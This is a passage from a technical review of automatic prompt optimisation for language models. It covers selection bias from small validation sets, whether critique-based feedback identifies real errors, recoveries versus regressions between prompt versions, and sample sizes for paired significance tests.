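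A larger search makes the problem worse if the validation set stays the same, because more candidates mean more chances for an unusually lucky score:

| Candidates | Excess with 50 cases (points) | Excess with 500 cases (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 4 |
| 100 | 16 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 21 | 7 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates, so a modest increase in validation cases can make up for a much larger search. Keeping the excess at 12 points takes about 90 cases for 100 candidates and about 150 for 1,000.

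Real candidates differ in quality, so choosing the one with the highest score helps somewhat. In the model that Hu and Tang use, the winner's true lead over the average candidate is a fraction $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$ of its measured lead, where $s$ is the spread in true quality and $e$ is the spread due to chance. If true accuracies vary by 3 points and each candidate is tested on 50 cases, the best of 20 candidates scores 13.3 points above average, but its true lead is only 2.4 points. With 500 cases, its measured lead is 6.8 points and its true lead is 4.6. The larger set therefore gives both a better winner and a more accurate score, provided the optimiser can run every candidate on all 500 cases.

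Noise also leads optimisers to accept harmful changes. Suppose a rewrite is truly 6.5 points worse than the current version, and the standard error of the measured difference is also 6.5 points. The rewrite will still score higher about 16% of the time, by an average of 3.4 points. An optimiser that tested 20 such rewrites, each on fresh cases, would accept about three.

### When candidates share cases

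The formula assumes that the candidates' errors are independent, but similar prompts scored on the same cases tend to fail together. An easy set of cases then raises every score, which doesn't affect which candidate wins. If the errors have correlation $\rho$, the expected excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. In the example with 50 cases, a correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 12 points to about 9, and 0.9 reduces it to about 4. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 44 to 60% of the error variance in a rewrite's measured gain was specific to that rewrite, and the rest was shared by all rewrites from the same round.

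Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, estimate the effect without assuming independence. They draw thousands of random resamples of the test cases, using the same resample for every prompt. Within each resample, they compute every prompt's gain over the original prompt, subtract that prompt's gain on the full test set, and record the largest result. The average of these largest results is the gain the best prompt would show by chance if none were truly better than the original.

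They applied this to 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments, judged by accuracy on whichever of eight identity groups the model handled worst. The best prompt gained 1.9 points, but chance alone would give 2.7, so the improvement may not be real. Chance gains are about three times as large for the worst group as for the whole test set, because each group has fewer cases and which group is worst can change. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs that may contradict each other, the best prompt gained more than chance would explain.

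A score can also drop from validation to test for reasons other than selecting examples by score. In Khattab and colleagues' GSM8K experiments, a program with reasoning and selected examples scored 80.3% on the 300 validation problems and 72.9% on the test, a drop of 7.4 points. Most of that drop probably came from an easier validation set, because the same program with randomly drawn, human-written examples fell by 6.2 points, from 78.6% to 72.4%, although no one had selected those examples by score.

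### Using the same validation set again

Developers usually do several runs, changing the random seed, optimiser or proposer, and often keep the same validation set. Ten runs with 20 candidates each amount to a search over 200 candidates. If the candidates' errors are independent, the best candidate's score on 50 cases should be about 18 points too high, compared with 12 points for one run. A published comparison that tries many methods on one test set and reports the best has the same problem.

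Reusing validation cases can do more harm if earlier scores influence later candidates. On a yes-or-no task with 100 validation cases, the best of 100 programs that guess at random will score about 63%. But a developer who sees all the scores can reverse the answers of every program that scored below 50% and then take a majority vote. The programs now score about 54% each on the validation cases, and the vote scores about 79%. On new cases, the vote is still right only half the time. The 100 scores together revealed a lot about the validation answers, even though the developer never saw them.

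Statisticians study this problem as adaptive data analysis. Hu and Tang cite 2015 work by Dwork and colleagues and by Blum and Hardt that puts limits on the overfitting caused by reusing a holdout set. Prompt optimisers exploit scores much less efficiently than the voting trick, but the overfitting is still large on small sets. When Hu and Tang's small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for 11 to 20 rounds, reusing the same cases inflated the final score by 13.6 points with 16 cases, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256. With 16 cases, the measured gain from MIPROv2, a later version of MIPRO, was up to 7 points too high.

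The inflation grows more slowly once the optimiser has accepted a rewrite. With 16 cases, rewrites accepted in the first round overstated their gains by 9.1 points on average, while rewrites that replaced an already selected version overstated theirs by 5.2. A current version that scored well by luck is harder to beat, which limits further inflation but may also make the optimiser reject real improvements. Drawing new cases each round avoids carrying the luck forward, but in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it, with three runs, the final prompt was no better.

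In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the original and final versions on 64 held-out cases removed the average bias from the reported gain, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

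## Written feedback and whether it finds the real fault, from 2023

OPRO showed its proposer which prompts had scored well, but not why the others had failed. ProTeGi (2023) and TextGrad (2024) added an explanation by having a language model criticise the task model's outputs and turn the criticism into advice on changing the prompt. Their developers compared this advice to a gradient, the quantity a training program uses to decide which way to adjust each weight of a neural network. The comparison implies that the advice follows from the errors and will improve the prompt. Several groups have since tested whether this is true.

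### Three calls

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, set out the usual procedure. The task model answers a few training cases, and a scorer evaluates the answers. Three calls to a language model follow:

1. The first call criticises the outputs. It sees the inputs, the outputs and the evaluations, which normally include the right answers. It doesn't see the prompt.
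2. The second call turns the criticism into advice on the prompt. It sees the current prompt, the inputs, the outputs and the criticism, but not the evaluations.
3. The third call rewrites the prompt. It sees the current prompt and the advice, but no cases.

The analogy comes from the chain rule in calculus. If $\theta$ is the prompt, $\hat{y}$ the output and $\mathcal{L}$ a measure of how bad the output is, then

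$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta}=\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \hat{y}}\cdot\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial \theta}.$$

The first call corresponds to $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\hat{y}$, the second produces the whole product, and the third takes a step in the direction that product indicates. In a neural network, a small enough step against the gradient lowers the loss on the cases used to compute it, but a change to text may not. If the first call misdiagnoses a failure, the later calls can't check its criticism against the right answers because they don't receive them.

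ProTeGi uses a more compact version, in which one model call takes the prompt and some failed cases and returns reasons for the failures. Another call uses these reasons to write new prompts. ProTeGi keeps several of the best prompts in each round and uses most of its scoring runs on the promising ones. TextGrad can also pass criticism back through several steps. In the encyclopaedia pipeline, it would turn criticism of the final answer into criticism of the search query, and then into advice on the prompt that produced the query.

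A proposer can identify the real fault and still write a prompt that doesn't address it. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, ran ProTeGi on a task that asks whether a walk ends where it began. One failed case read "Turn around. Turn right. Take 5 steps. Take 2 steps." The task model, Llama-2-70B, had treated "turn around" as a step backwards and concluded that the walk ended at its starting point. GPT-4, the proposer, gave three possible reasons, including the correct one, that the model might be misreading the instructions to turn. But the new prompt only explained what forward, backward, left and right mean, and didn't mention turning.

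### Similar advice for real and faked errors

Ma and colleagues compared five optimisers on four tasks and two task models, with the same starting prompts and search procedure. One optimiser, a version of APE's loop, only paraphrased the best prompts and was given no information about errors. In many of the tests it did about as well as the methods that analysed errors.

The researchers then altered Llama's recorded answers to all the training cases and showed GPT-4 a sample of them as if they were real mistakes. The final prompts did about as well as those based on real errors on three of the tasks, and slightly worse on counting objects.

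To find out why, Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 sort its feedback on the counting task by the problem it identified. One common complaint was that the prompt didn't state that "a" or "an" means one object. This made up 20% of the feedback on Llama's real errors, 22.7% on GPT-3.5's and 12% on the faked ones. Most of the other complaints also appeared in all three sets. The two models may well make similar mistakes, which could explain the overlap between their sets but not the overlap with the faked errors. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 was guessing from what it already knew about counting tasks. From the second round on, more than half of its feedback repeated a point it had made about an earlier version of the same prompt.

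Some of the feedback was useful, though. When the researchers took ProTeGi's prompts after one or two rounds and searched only for better wordings of them, the results beat paraphrases of the starting prompts on most tasks. They also beat ProTeGi's own best prompts on most tasks. So the early feedback had added something useful, but the rewriting step had often worded it badly.

Even good advice helps only if the task model follows it. Ma and colleagues added simple instructions to the prompts, such as repeating the input before answering. In most rounds, GPT-3.5 followed them less than 30% of the time and Llama less than 50%. An unrelated instruction could also change the answer. GPT-3.5 correctly judged that a walk of seven steps out and seven back ends at its starting point, but with the extra instruction it copied out the input and then gave the wrong answer. Both models are old, and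 newer ones follow instructions much better.

### Training on wrong answers

Melcer and colleagues ran a similar test with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in every role. They replaced the right answers to the training cases with false ones:

| Dataset | Training, validation and test cases | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 30, 50, 198 | The next option in the list |
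| Web of Lies (puzzles about who is telling the truth) | 30, 50, 120 | A random answer |
| Multistep Arithmetic (sums with invented operators) | 30, 50, 120 | The right number plus a random integer from −10 to 10 |

Each run went through the training cases once, three at a time. In the simpler runs, every new prompt replaced the old one, and the researchers did 30 runs per setting. In the validated runs, the optimiser wrote three prompts for each batch and kept the best one only if it beat the current prompt on the validation set. These runs used far more tokens, so the researchers did only five per setting.

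If the advice worked like a gradient, false answers should have led to much worse prompts. Melcer and colleagues found no significant loss on any of the three datasets, but their tests differed in statistical power, the chance of detecting a real loss. If false answers lowered accuracy by 0.8 standard deviations of the variation between runs, a large effect, each comparison with 30 runs would detect the loss 79% of the time, and each with five runs only 12% of the time. The validated runs therefore provide very little evidence, and even the simpler runs could have missed a moderate loss.

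The researchers attribute the gains mainly to general advice, such as to reason step by step, keep answers within the length limit or avoid answering "unknown". A proposer can give such advice whether or not the stated answers are right. Other results support this explanation. Asking Claude to improve the prompt without showing it any cases raised accuracy significantly on GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic. But in the simpler runs, feedback on real outputs did better than asking without cases on Web of Lies and Multistep Arithmetic, so the cases do contribute something.

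Removing the answers did cause a significant loss on Web of Lies, so false answers were better than none. Perhaps the proposer can still infer from a false "yes, no, yes" that most puzzles have a definite solution. False answers may do more harm in validation than in training. On Multistep Arithmetic, runs that also used false answers to choose between prompts did significantly worse than runs that used the right answers for this choice, although this was an exploratory test with five runs per group.

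Melcer and colleagues also looked for overfitting by running the optimiser through the 30 training cases ten times. Accuracy on those cases was about the same after ten passes as after one. When the training answers were false, the optimised prompts did not get the model to reproduce them. A neural network trained this way would normally memorise the answers, true or false. This optimiser fitted its examples too loosely to overfit them or to learn much from them.

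In another experiment on Web of Lies, the researchers looked at why validation sometimes helps. Writing five new prompts per batch and keeping the best was significantly better than accepting every rewrite, but writing one and rejecting it if it scored worse was not. This fits Chen's results, in which trying many prompts also worked better.

### Failures, successes or no cases at all

A proposer can be shown failures, successes, both or neither. *What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) compared nine strategies in a search modelled on GEPA, with the small model Qwen3.5-9B as both task model and proposer. In each of 20 rounds, the task model answered 20 training cases using the current prompt, and the optimiser drew five groups of three cases from those 20. The proposer wrote one new prompt from each group. In eight of the strategies, a new prompt had to beat the old one on three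 cases before it was tested on the validation set.

The table shows the gain on held-out cases in percentage points. LiveBench-Math and OlympiadBench contain competition mathematics, and IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Strategy | LiveBench-Math | OlympiadBench | GPQA | HotpotQA | IFBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures only | 33.7 | 7.6 | −3.1 | −0.7 | 2.3 | 8.0 |
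| Balanced mix of failures and successes | 28.2 | 6.2 | −2.7 | −0.7 | 6.2 | 7.5 |
| Random mix | 13.3 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Random mix, with subject knowledge requested | 12.9 | 4.7 | −0.9 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| Random mix, with subject knowledge forbidden | 10.5 | 6.9 | −0.7 | −0.2 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Random mix, with a judge choosing the prompt | 8.5 | 0.2 | 1.1 | −1.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Random mix alternating with no cases | 12.6 | 3.6 | −2.7 | 7.8 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
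| No cases | 12.2 | 5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| No cases and no three-case test | 6.8 | 5.1 | −3.6 | −0.9 | −0.5 | 1.4 |

No strategy was best on every dataset. Reading only failures had the highest average gain because of LiveBench-Math. Without that dataset, its average gain drops to 1.5 points, and the alternating strategy leads with 3.3. Some of the gain on LiveBench-Math may also have come from shorter responses, since any response that reached the 4,096-token limit counted as a failure.

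A proposer that read no cases still gained 4.5 points on average when its prompts had to pass the three-case test, compared with 1.4 points when they didn't. The setup with the test also had five prompts to choose from instead of one, so the two effects are hard to separate. Either way, using cases to choose between prompts helped about as much as using them to write prompts.

On GPQA, eight of the nine strategies changed the prompt, and all eight gained between 4.0 and 7.3 points on the validation set but lost between 0.4 and 3.6 on the test set. This looks like selection inflation, but all eight comparisons use the same starting prompt scores, so they would all shift together if that prompt happened to score low on the 150 validation cases or high on the 150 test cases. The ninth strategy kept the original prompt and still appeared to gain 1.1 points, so differences of about a point can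 come from rerunning the same test. Zhou and Cheng ran each search only once, so they did not measure how much the results vary between runs of the same search.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STEVE*, argue that feedback from correctly answered cases does harm. In their opening example, a prompt scored 74.1%. A rewrite based on a failed case raised the score to 88.9%, while a rewrite based on a correct one lowered it to 38.5%. Part of the reason may be that the model giving feedback is instructed to be "very creative, critical, and intelligent", so it may invent a fault when the answer is right.

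The harm was much smaller over full runs. With GPT-3.5 as the task model and GPT-4o as the proposer, Xu and colleagues report these test accuracies:

| Cases used for feedback | GSM8K | StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | Counting objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting prompt) | 76.3% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Successes only | 76.5% | 86.8% | 76.1% |
| Both | 82.5% | 90.1% | 87.1% |
| Failures only | 84.1% | 91.5% | 92.2% |
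| Failures only, with a check on solved cases | 86.2% | 93.2% | 95.7% |

Successes alone barely changed accuracy. The two falls are less than two points each, on test sets of 100 questions. The optimiser uses a validation set to choose its final prompt and can return the original one, which limits the damage from a bad rewrite. The figures in the third row are identical to those for plain TextGrad in the main comparison, so this row probably shows plain TextGrad. If so, the check on solved cases and the larger number of candidates also contribute to the gap between this row and the last.

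Failures may work better than random cases partly because they give the optimiser something to fix. With the starting prompt on the counting task, a random batch of four cases would contain no failures about 37% of the time.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Zhou and Cheng never tested successes alone, and their balanced groups contained at least one failure whenever one was available. Their three-case test would also have stopped many destructive rewrites. Other optimisers, such as MIPRO and ADOPT, use successes without asking for criticism of them. StraGo, an optimiser from 2024, uses them to avoid breaking cases that already work. There is good evidence that criticising only correct answers doesn't help, but it doesn't show that a proposer should never be given correct answers.

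### A check on solved cases

Reading only failures has its own risk. In an example from Xu and colleagues, accuracy first rose to 88.9%, then fell to 73.2% after 12 rounds as the prompt grew to more than 1,000 tokens. STEVE therefore adds a gate. In each round, the proposer reads four failed cases and writes three candidates. The optimiser tests them on those four cases and on 20 others, drawn from the cases that the starting prompt answered correctly. It accepts the best candidate only if

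$$I > \lambda_t R, \qquad \lambda_t = 1.5 + 0.1t,$$

where $I$ is the gain in accuracy on the four failed cases, $R$ is the loss on the 20 solved ones and $t$ is the number of rounds so far.

This gate can accept a candidate that lowers overall accuracy. In the first round, a candidate that fixes two of the four failures can pass even if it breaks six of the 20 solved cases, because $1.5 \times 0.3 = 0.45$, which is less than 0.5. If the old prompt answers 78% of all cases correctly, and these rates hold generally, the candidate fixes half of the 22% that were wrong but breaks 30% of the 78% that were right, so overall accuracy falls by about 12 points. To reject every candidate that lowers overall accuracy, $\lambda$ would have to be about 3.5, the ratio of solved to failed cases, but it only reaches 2.6 by the twelfth round.

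Even so, the gate added between 1.7 and 3.5 points in the experiments above. Stricter settings did worse on the counting task, but the test had only 100 questions, so the smaller differences could be chance. In a later comparison with GPT-5.4 mini as the task model, the full method beat TextGrad by 8 and 10 points on two hard symbolic tasks. On larger test sets, its lead was much smaller, at 0.1 points on 1,009 mathematics problems and 0.5 points on 800 programming problems.

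### Why proposers write wrong changes

One cause of mistaken feedback is that the model writing it guesses from prior knowledge. In one of Ma and colleagues' counting runs, the prompt already included an instruction to pay particular attention to "a" and "an" because they imply one item, but GPT-4's feedback was that the prompt did not make this clear. GPT-4 also made opposite guesses about these words, suggesting in one piece of feedback that the model might overlook an item introduced by "a" and in another that it might count the item twice.

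Guessing at the cause of a failure can make a prompt much worse when the guesses don't include the real fault. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues started GEPA from a deliberately defective prompt on GSM8K, and accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%. Their own optimiser, VISTA, first generates labelled hypotheses about the cause of a failure, then rewrites the prompt in a separate step.

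Small batches are another cause, because a few cases can make a false rule look true. In one of Melcer and colleagues' runs on Web of Lies, a language model judged the outputs without access to the right answers. In one batch, the task model had answered "unknown" throughout all three puzzles. The judge assessed one puzzle as fully solvable, although one character's honesty could not be determined. The feedback call then inferred that the puzzles were designed to have definite answers. A later prompt included the rule that they were "ALWAYS" designed this way, and an instruction never to give up on determining whether someone was lying.

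The rule is false, but it raised accuracy on the test because "unknown" is rarely the right answer in this dataset, and the model was usually wrong when it answered "unknown". Melcer and colleagues tested the prompt's eight sections one at a time, and the section with this rule stood out. Feedback based on the real answers had to allow for "unknown", so it typically led to softer advice, such as to try several approaches first. The model often followed this advice only partly and gave up early, which lowered its score. More accurate feedback therefore produced a more accurate prompt that did worse on the test, though that prompt would still be better for a user whose puzzle has no definite answer.

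Three cases can't show how common an exception is. If "unknown" were right in one puzzle out of ten, 73% of random batches of three would contain no such puzzle. *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) avoids reacting to small batches by collecting many errors first, sorting them into types and writing advice only for the most frequent ones. Its method matched or beat the accuracy of leading methods while using about a third of the tokens and evaluations.

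A proposer can also turn a single case into a general rule. Xu and colleagues print a StrategyQA prompt after 12 rounds of feedback on failures without the gate. It includes an instruction to define what counts as a "project" for each entity, with categories such as TV shows, films and spin-offs. StrategyQA covers many kinds of subjects, so this instruction probably came from one question about an entertainer's career.

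The same prompt shows how a rewrite can lose an instruction. The original told the model to reason first and put "Answer: True" or "Answer: False" on the last line. The final version tells it to begin with the answer, so it can't use the reasoning that follows to reach that answer. The final version also tells the model to check its conclusion against "a known correct answer", which it won't have in use. That instruction may have come from the feedback call, which included the correct answers.

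An added instruction can do similar damage. *Optimization before Evaluation* describes a model that scored 97.4% on OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, with its original instruction and a few worked examples. The optimiser added a clause about the answer format. In one case, the model then gave the right answer in a form that the scorer rejected, probably because of the new clause. Since the model already answered nearly every question correctly, a rewrite could break far more answers than it could fix.

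A proposer can't work out from a score alone what went wrong. When Ma and colleagues ran OPRO on the task about walks, GPT-4 was given four earlier prompts with scores of 44, 52, 62 and 68. All four contained the same instruction in slightly different words, so the scores gave little indication of what had helped. GPT-4 was also given some sample problems with the task model's answers. At least one answer was wrong, but it wasn't marked as wrong and the correct answer wasn't included. GPT-4 wrote another paraphrase, which instructed the task model to "ascertain" whether the instructions would "guide you back to the starting point" but included no help with turning.

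A more detailed score can help a little. *Spec-Harness* (2026) uses GEPA to tune prompts for writing formal specifications, precise statements of what a program must do. A specification that violates one condition is much closer to correct than one with a syntax error, but a pass-or-fail score gives both zero. *Spec-Harness* therefore gives partial credit based on how serious the failure is, so that the optimiser can distinguish near misses from worse failures.

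## Fixing some cases and breaking others, from 2024

An accuracy score also doesn't show which cases a rewrite changed. Suppose one rewrite fixes two cases out of 100 and breaks none, while another fixes ten and breaks eight. Both raise accuracy by two points, but the second may well contain a mistake, because eight cases that used to work now fail.

To tell the two apart, a developer can run the old and new prompts on the same cases and compare the results one by one. A case that turns from wrong to right is a recovery, and one that turns from right to wrong is a regression. With $R$ recoveries and $G$ regressions,

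$$\text{net change} = R - G, \qquad \text{churn} = R + G.$$

Both rewrites have a net change of 2, but the first has a churn of 2 and the second a churn of 18. Calculating churn takes no extra model calls if the optimiser has saved each case's result.

### Prompts revised from failures alone

In *StraGo*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) observed that optimisers that revise a prompt using only its failures can break cases that already worked, especially when the failures are unusual. They called this prompt drift and measured it with the adverse correction rate, which is the share of right answers that become wrong, and the beneficial correction rate, which is the share of wrong answers that become right.

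These rates are easy to misread because they are shares of different groups. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, ProTeGi's final prompt fixed 34.6% of the wrong answers and broke 10.4% of the right ones. But the starting prompt had already answered 913 of the 1,173 questions correctly, so the final prompt fixed 90 answers and broke 95, and accuracy fell slightly. StraGo, Wu and colleagues' optimiser, fixed fewer answers (70) but broke only 41, so accuracy rose from 77.8% to about 80%.

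StraGo uses both solved and failed cases in each round. GPT-4 explains why each one succeeded or failed, writes a step-by-step strategy and uses it to revise the prompt. StraGo then merges a prompt based on a success with one based on a failure. When Wu and colleagues left out the solved cases on MedMCQA, another medical set, the prompt fixed 82 answers instead of 63 but broke 80 instead of 43, as calculated from the published rates. All these figures are somewhat flattering, because Wu and colleagues tested five prompts per method and reported the one with the best test score.

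Later results are mixed. *HERO* (Lu, Ossowski and colleagues, 2026) tuned prompts for writing database queries and Python code, and counted the cases fixed and broken by the rewrites that its optimiser accepted. The optimiser averaged 2.10 cases fixed per case broken when the proposer read 32 failed and 32 solved cases, and 1.81 when it read only the failed ones. (The main text gives 2.23 and 1.91.) The difference went the other way on one of the four benchmarks, and the proposer that read both kinds of case also had twice as many to learn from. On one set of database questions, GEPA broke about two cases for every three it fixed.

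Zhou and Cheng found that including solved cases among the examples an optimiser reads did not consistently keep it from breaking solved cases. On LiveBench-Math, the prompt from a search that read only failures broke 3 of the 40 test cases solved at the start, while the prompt from a search that read a balanced mix of failures and solved cases broke 10. On IFBench, the failures-only prompt broke 5 of 26 and the balanced-mix prompt broke 3. Each figure comes from a single search.

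### Following each case through an optimisation

Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, tracked individual cases across five benchmarks. GPT-5 rewrote the prompts for two task models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, over at most three rounds. From the second round, GPT-5 also received a list of every training and validation case that its previous rewrite had fixed or broken. Each rewrite became the starting point for the next, even if it had lowered accuracy. Most runs returned the rewrite with the best validation score, and some returned the last one.

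| Benchmark | Task model | Test cases | Accuracy change (points) | Recoveries | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | GPT-4.1 Mini | 30 | −3.3 | 3 | 4 |
| PUPA (removing private details from requests) | GPT-4o-mini | 38 | 10.5 | 7 | 3 |
| PUPA | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38 | 26.3 | 10 | 0 |
| IFBench | GPT-4o-mini | 42 | 4.8 | 6 | 4 |
| IFBench | GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 23.8 | 12 | 2 |
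| Hearsay (applying a US rule of evidence) | GPT-4o-mini | 49 | −2.0 | 8 | 9 |
| Hearsay | GPT-4.1 Mini | 49 | 2.0 | 7 | 6 |
| MMLU (exam questions in six subjects) | GPT-4o-mini | 393 | 2.0 | 31 | 23 |
| MMLU | GPT-4.1 Mini | 393 | 2.3 | 17 | 8 |

With GPT-4o-mini on the hearsay task, the number of right answers fell by only one, but 17 of the 49 outcomes changed. In five of the nine rows, the number of changed outcomes was at least five times the net change in right answers.

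In the other hearsay run, the rewrite looked sensible but broke almost as many test cases as it fixed. The original instruction was "Decide whether the given statement is hearsay." GPT-5 replaced it with a six-step procedure that covers whether the evidence is a statement, whether someone made it outside court and what it is meant to prove. GPT-4.1 Mini's score rose from 19 out of 25 to 24 on the validation set, but only from 35 out of 49 to 36 on the test set, where the rewrite fixed seven cases and broke six.

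Of the 20 rewrites the optimiser adopted outside MMLU, nine broke more training cases than they fixed and six lowered validation accuracy. In the hearsay run with GPT-4o-mini, the first rewrite fixed one validation case and broke seven. Given the report on these changes, GPT-5 wrote a second prompt that fixed seven and broke none. The final prompt still did slightly worse on the test set than the original.

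Across the 17 runs that returned a rewritten prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation cases and 5.2 on the test cases. About 66% of the gain carried over, although the figure in the paper's introduction is 61%. Validation accuracy rose in 12 runs, but test accuracy fell by one case in three of them. Some drop from validation to test was to be expected, because the validation cases were used both to choose prompts and to inform the proposer. Mitra and Mahmud found little sign of word-for-word copying, though their check can't detect paraphrases. Sixteen of the 19 final prompts shared no eight-word sequence with the benchmark data, and the other three shared only generic phrases.

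In a separate experiment with an earlier version of the optimiser, the proposer was given the 64 hearsay test cases. Accuracy on them rose from 68.8% with the starting prompt to 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when the proposer had not been given them. Including the test cases therefore made the gain more than five times as large.

Mitra and Mahmud also tested whether the report on broken cases helps. They continued the hearsay run with GPT-4o-mini from the same first rewrite, five times with the report and five times without it. The report reduced the average number of the 25 training cases that changed outcome per round from 5.2 to 3.1, and regressions from 2.5 to 1.4. But it made little difference to test accuracy, which ended up 5.3 points below the original prompt's with the report and 5.7 points below without it. The proposer also received extra instructions along with the report, and these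 may explain part of the effect.

### Testing whether the difference is real

The main runs used one random seed and small test sets, so many of the gains in the table could be chance. McNemar's test is designed for paired results like these. It uses only the cases that changed, because a case that both prompts get right, or both get wrong, doesn't show which prompt is better. If the prompts were equally good, each changed case would be as likely to be a recovery as a regression. The p-value is the probability that chance would then split the changed cases at least as unevenly as observed.

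On IFBench with GPT-4.1 Mini, 14 cases changed, with 12 recoveries and 2 regressions. There are $2^{14}$, or 16,384, equally likely sequences of 14 tosses. One of them has no tails, 14 have one and 91 have two. Doubling their total share, to include splits that are just as uneven in the other direction, gives

$$p = 2\times\frac{1+14+91}{16{,}384}\approx 0.013.$$

Chance alone would rarely produce such a split. The hearsay run with GPT-4o-mini had 8 recoveries and 9 regressions, which is as even as 17 cases can be, so $p = 1$. The approximate 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 19 points to a gain of 14, so the two prompts may not be equally good, but the test gives almost no evidence of which is better.

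Across the whole table, the test gives a p-value below 0.05 in only one other row, PUPA with GPT-4.1 Mini, where 10 recoveries and no regressions give 0.002. But making nine comparisons increases the chance of a false positive. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which compares prompts for sorting scanned documents, addresses this problem by combining the exact form of McNemar's test with the Holm–Bonferroni correction. Applied to this table, the correction multiplies the smallest of the nine p-values by nine and the next by eight, which gives 0.018 for PUPA and 0.10 for IFBench. Only the PUPA gain remains statistically significant.

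On MedQA, StraGo's 70 recoveries and 41 regressions give a p-value of about 0.008, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests because its prompt was selected as the best of five on the test set. A developer who runs the significance test on the same validation set used to pick the winning prompt will also overstate the evidence.

### Changes that come from rerunning the model

A model can answer the same question differently on another run, so some outcomes change even when the prompt doesn't. Mitra and Mahmud set the task models' temperature to 0 to minimise this random variation, but when they reran an unchanged prompt on the 42 IFBench test cases, one outcome still changed. A rewritten prompt for the same task and model had changed ten, so random variation probably explains only a small part of those changes. However, a single rerun is a rough measure, and one change in 42 is compatible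 with a true rate as high as 13%.

The amount of noise depends heavily on the model and the task. Han and Kim scored their original prompt twice and found new violations in at most 0.7% of cases for any requirement. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), 221 of 4,116 outcomes, or 5.4%, changed between two runs of the same models on the same questions. One model had no changes, while another had 32, about 11% of its questions. A developer therefore needs to measure the noise for their own model and cases by running the old prompt at least twice before comparing it with a new one.

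Noise adds equally to recoveries and regressions on average. If a model answers a case correctly with probability $q$, the chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one is $q(1-q)$, and the chance of the reverse is the same. If 5% of answers change between right and wrong from one run to the next, two runs of the same prompt on 200 cases would show about five recoveries and five regressions. McNemar's test allows for this because it treats changes in both directions as equally likely. But a rule that rejects any regression could reject the original prompt when it is compared with itself. A developer has to run both prompts on a case several times to find out whether the rewrite broke it.

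Real regressions may also share a single cause. In Han and Kim's HotpotQA experiment, 1,092 of the 1,110 new violations of the rule about citing sources came from responses that had hit the length limit.

### How many test cases are needed

The number of test cases needed depends on both the gain and the churn. Score each case as +1 for a recovery, −1 for a regression and 0 for no change. The average of these scores is the accuracy gain $\delta$. If a share $c$ of cases changes, the variance of one score is $c-\delta^2$, which is close to $c$ when the gain is small. The standard error of the gain over $n$ cases is then about $\sqrt{c/n}$.

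For a result to count as significant at the usual 5% level, the measured gain has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true gain of exactly that size would pass only half the time, because the measured gain falls below the true one in half of all tests. To pass 80% of the time, the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Solving $\delta = 2.80\sqrt{c/n}$ for $n$ gives

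$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,c}{\delta^2}.$$

This is a slightly simplified version of the formula that Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, uses for comparing two models on the same questions. With 25% churn, detecting a gain of 10 points takes about 200 cases, and detecting a gain of 3 points takes about 2,200:

| Churn | Cases for a 10-point gain | Cases for a 5-point gain | Cases for a 3-point gain |
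|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 310 | 870 |
| 25% | 200 | 790 | 2,200 |
| 35% | 270 | 1,100 | 3,100 |

The same formula gives the smallest gain that a finished test could reliably have detected. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares two methods of answering questions about videos. Of 200 cases, 18 changed in one direction and 17 in the other. The smallest difference such a test could reliably detect is 8.3 points, and it would miss a smaller one more than 20% of the time. For the hearsay task with GPT-4o-mini, which had 49 test cases and 35% churn, the smallest reliably detectable gain is about 24 points. For MMLU with the same model, it is about 5 points, and the measured gain was 2 points.

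Lower churn makes a given gain easier to confirm. In Mitra and Mahmud's experiment, the report on broken cases reduced churn by 40% on the training set but by only 17% on the test set, and the test-set reduction could be due to chance. If churn on the test set had also fallen by 40%, a test would need 40% fewer cases to confirm the same gain.

Rerunning the same cases helps much less than adding new ones. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes between the noise that comes from answering the same question again and the noise that comes from having a limited set of questions. Averaging over several runs reduces only the first kind. If churn is 25% and 5% of outcomes change on a plain rerun, even unlimited runs would only reduce the number of cases needed to detect a 10-point gain from about 200 to about 160.

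Pairing the results helps more. Across 40 comparisons of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that a paired test typically needs less than half as many questions as the usual formula for separate samples gives. But a common shortcut for calculating the number can make the sample too small. It takes a sample size meant for separate samples and reduces it according to the correlation between the two sets of results. For accuracies of 60% and 65% with a correlation of 0.3, the right number is 1,028 cases, but the shortcut gives 515 with several widely used calculators.

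## Rewriting the structure of a pipeline, 2024 to 2026

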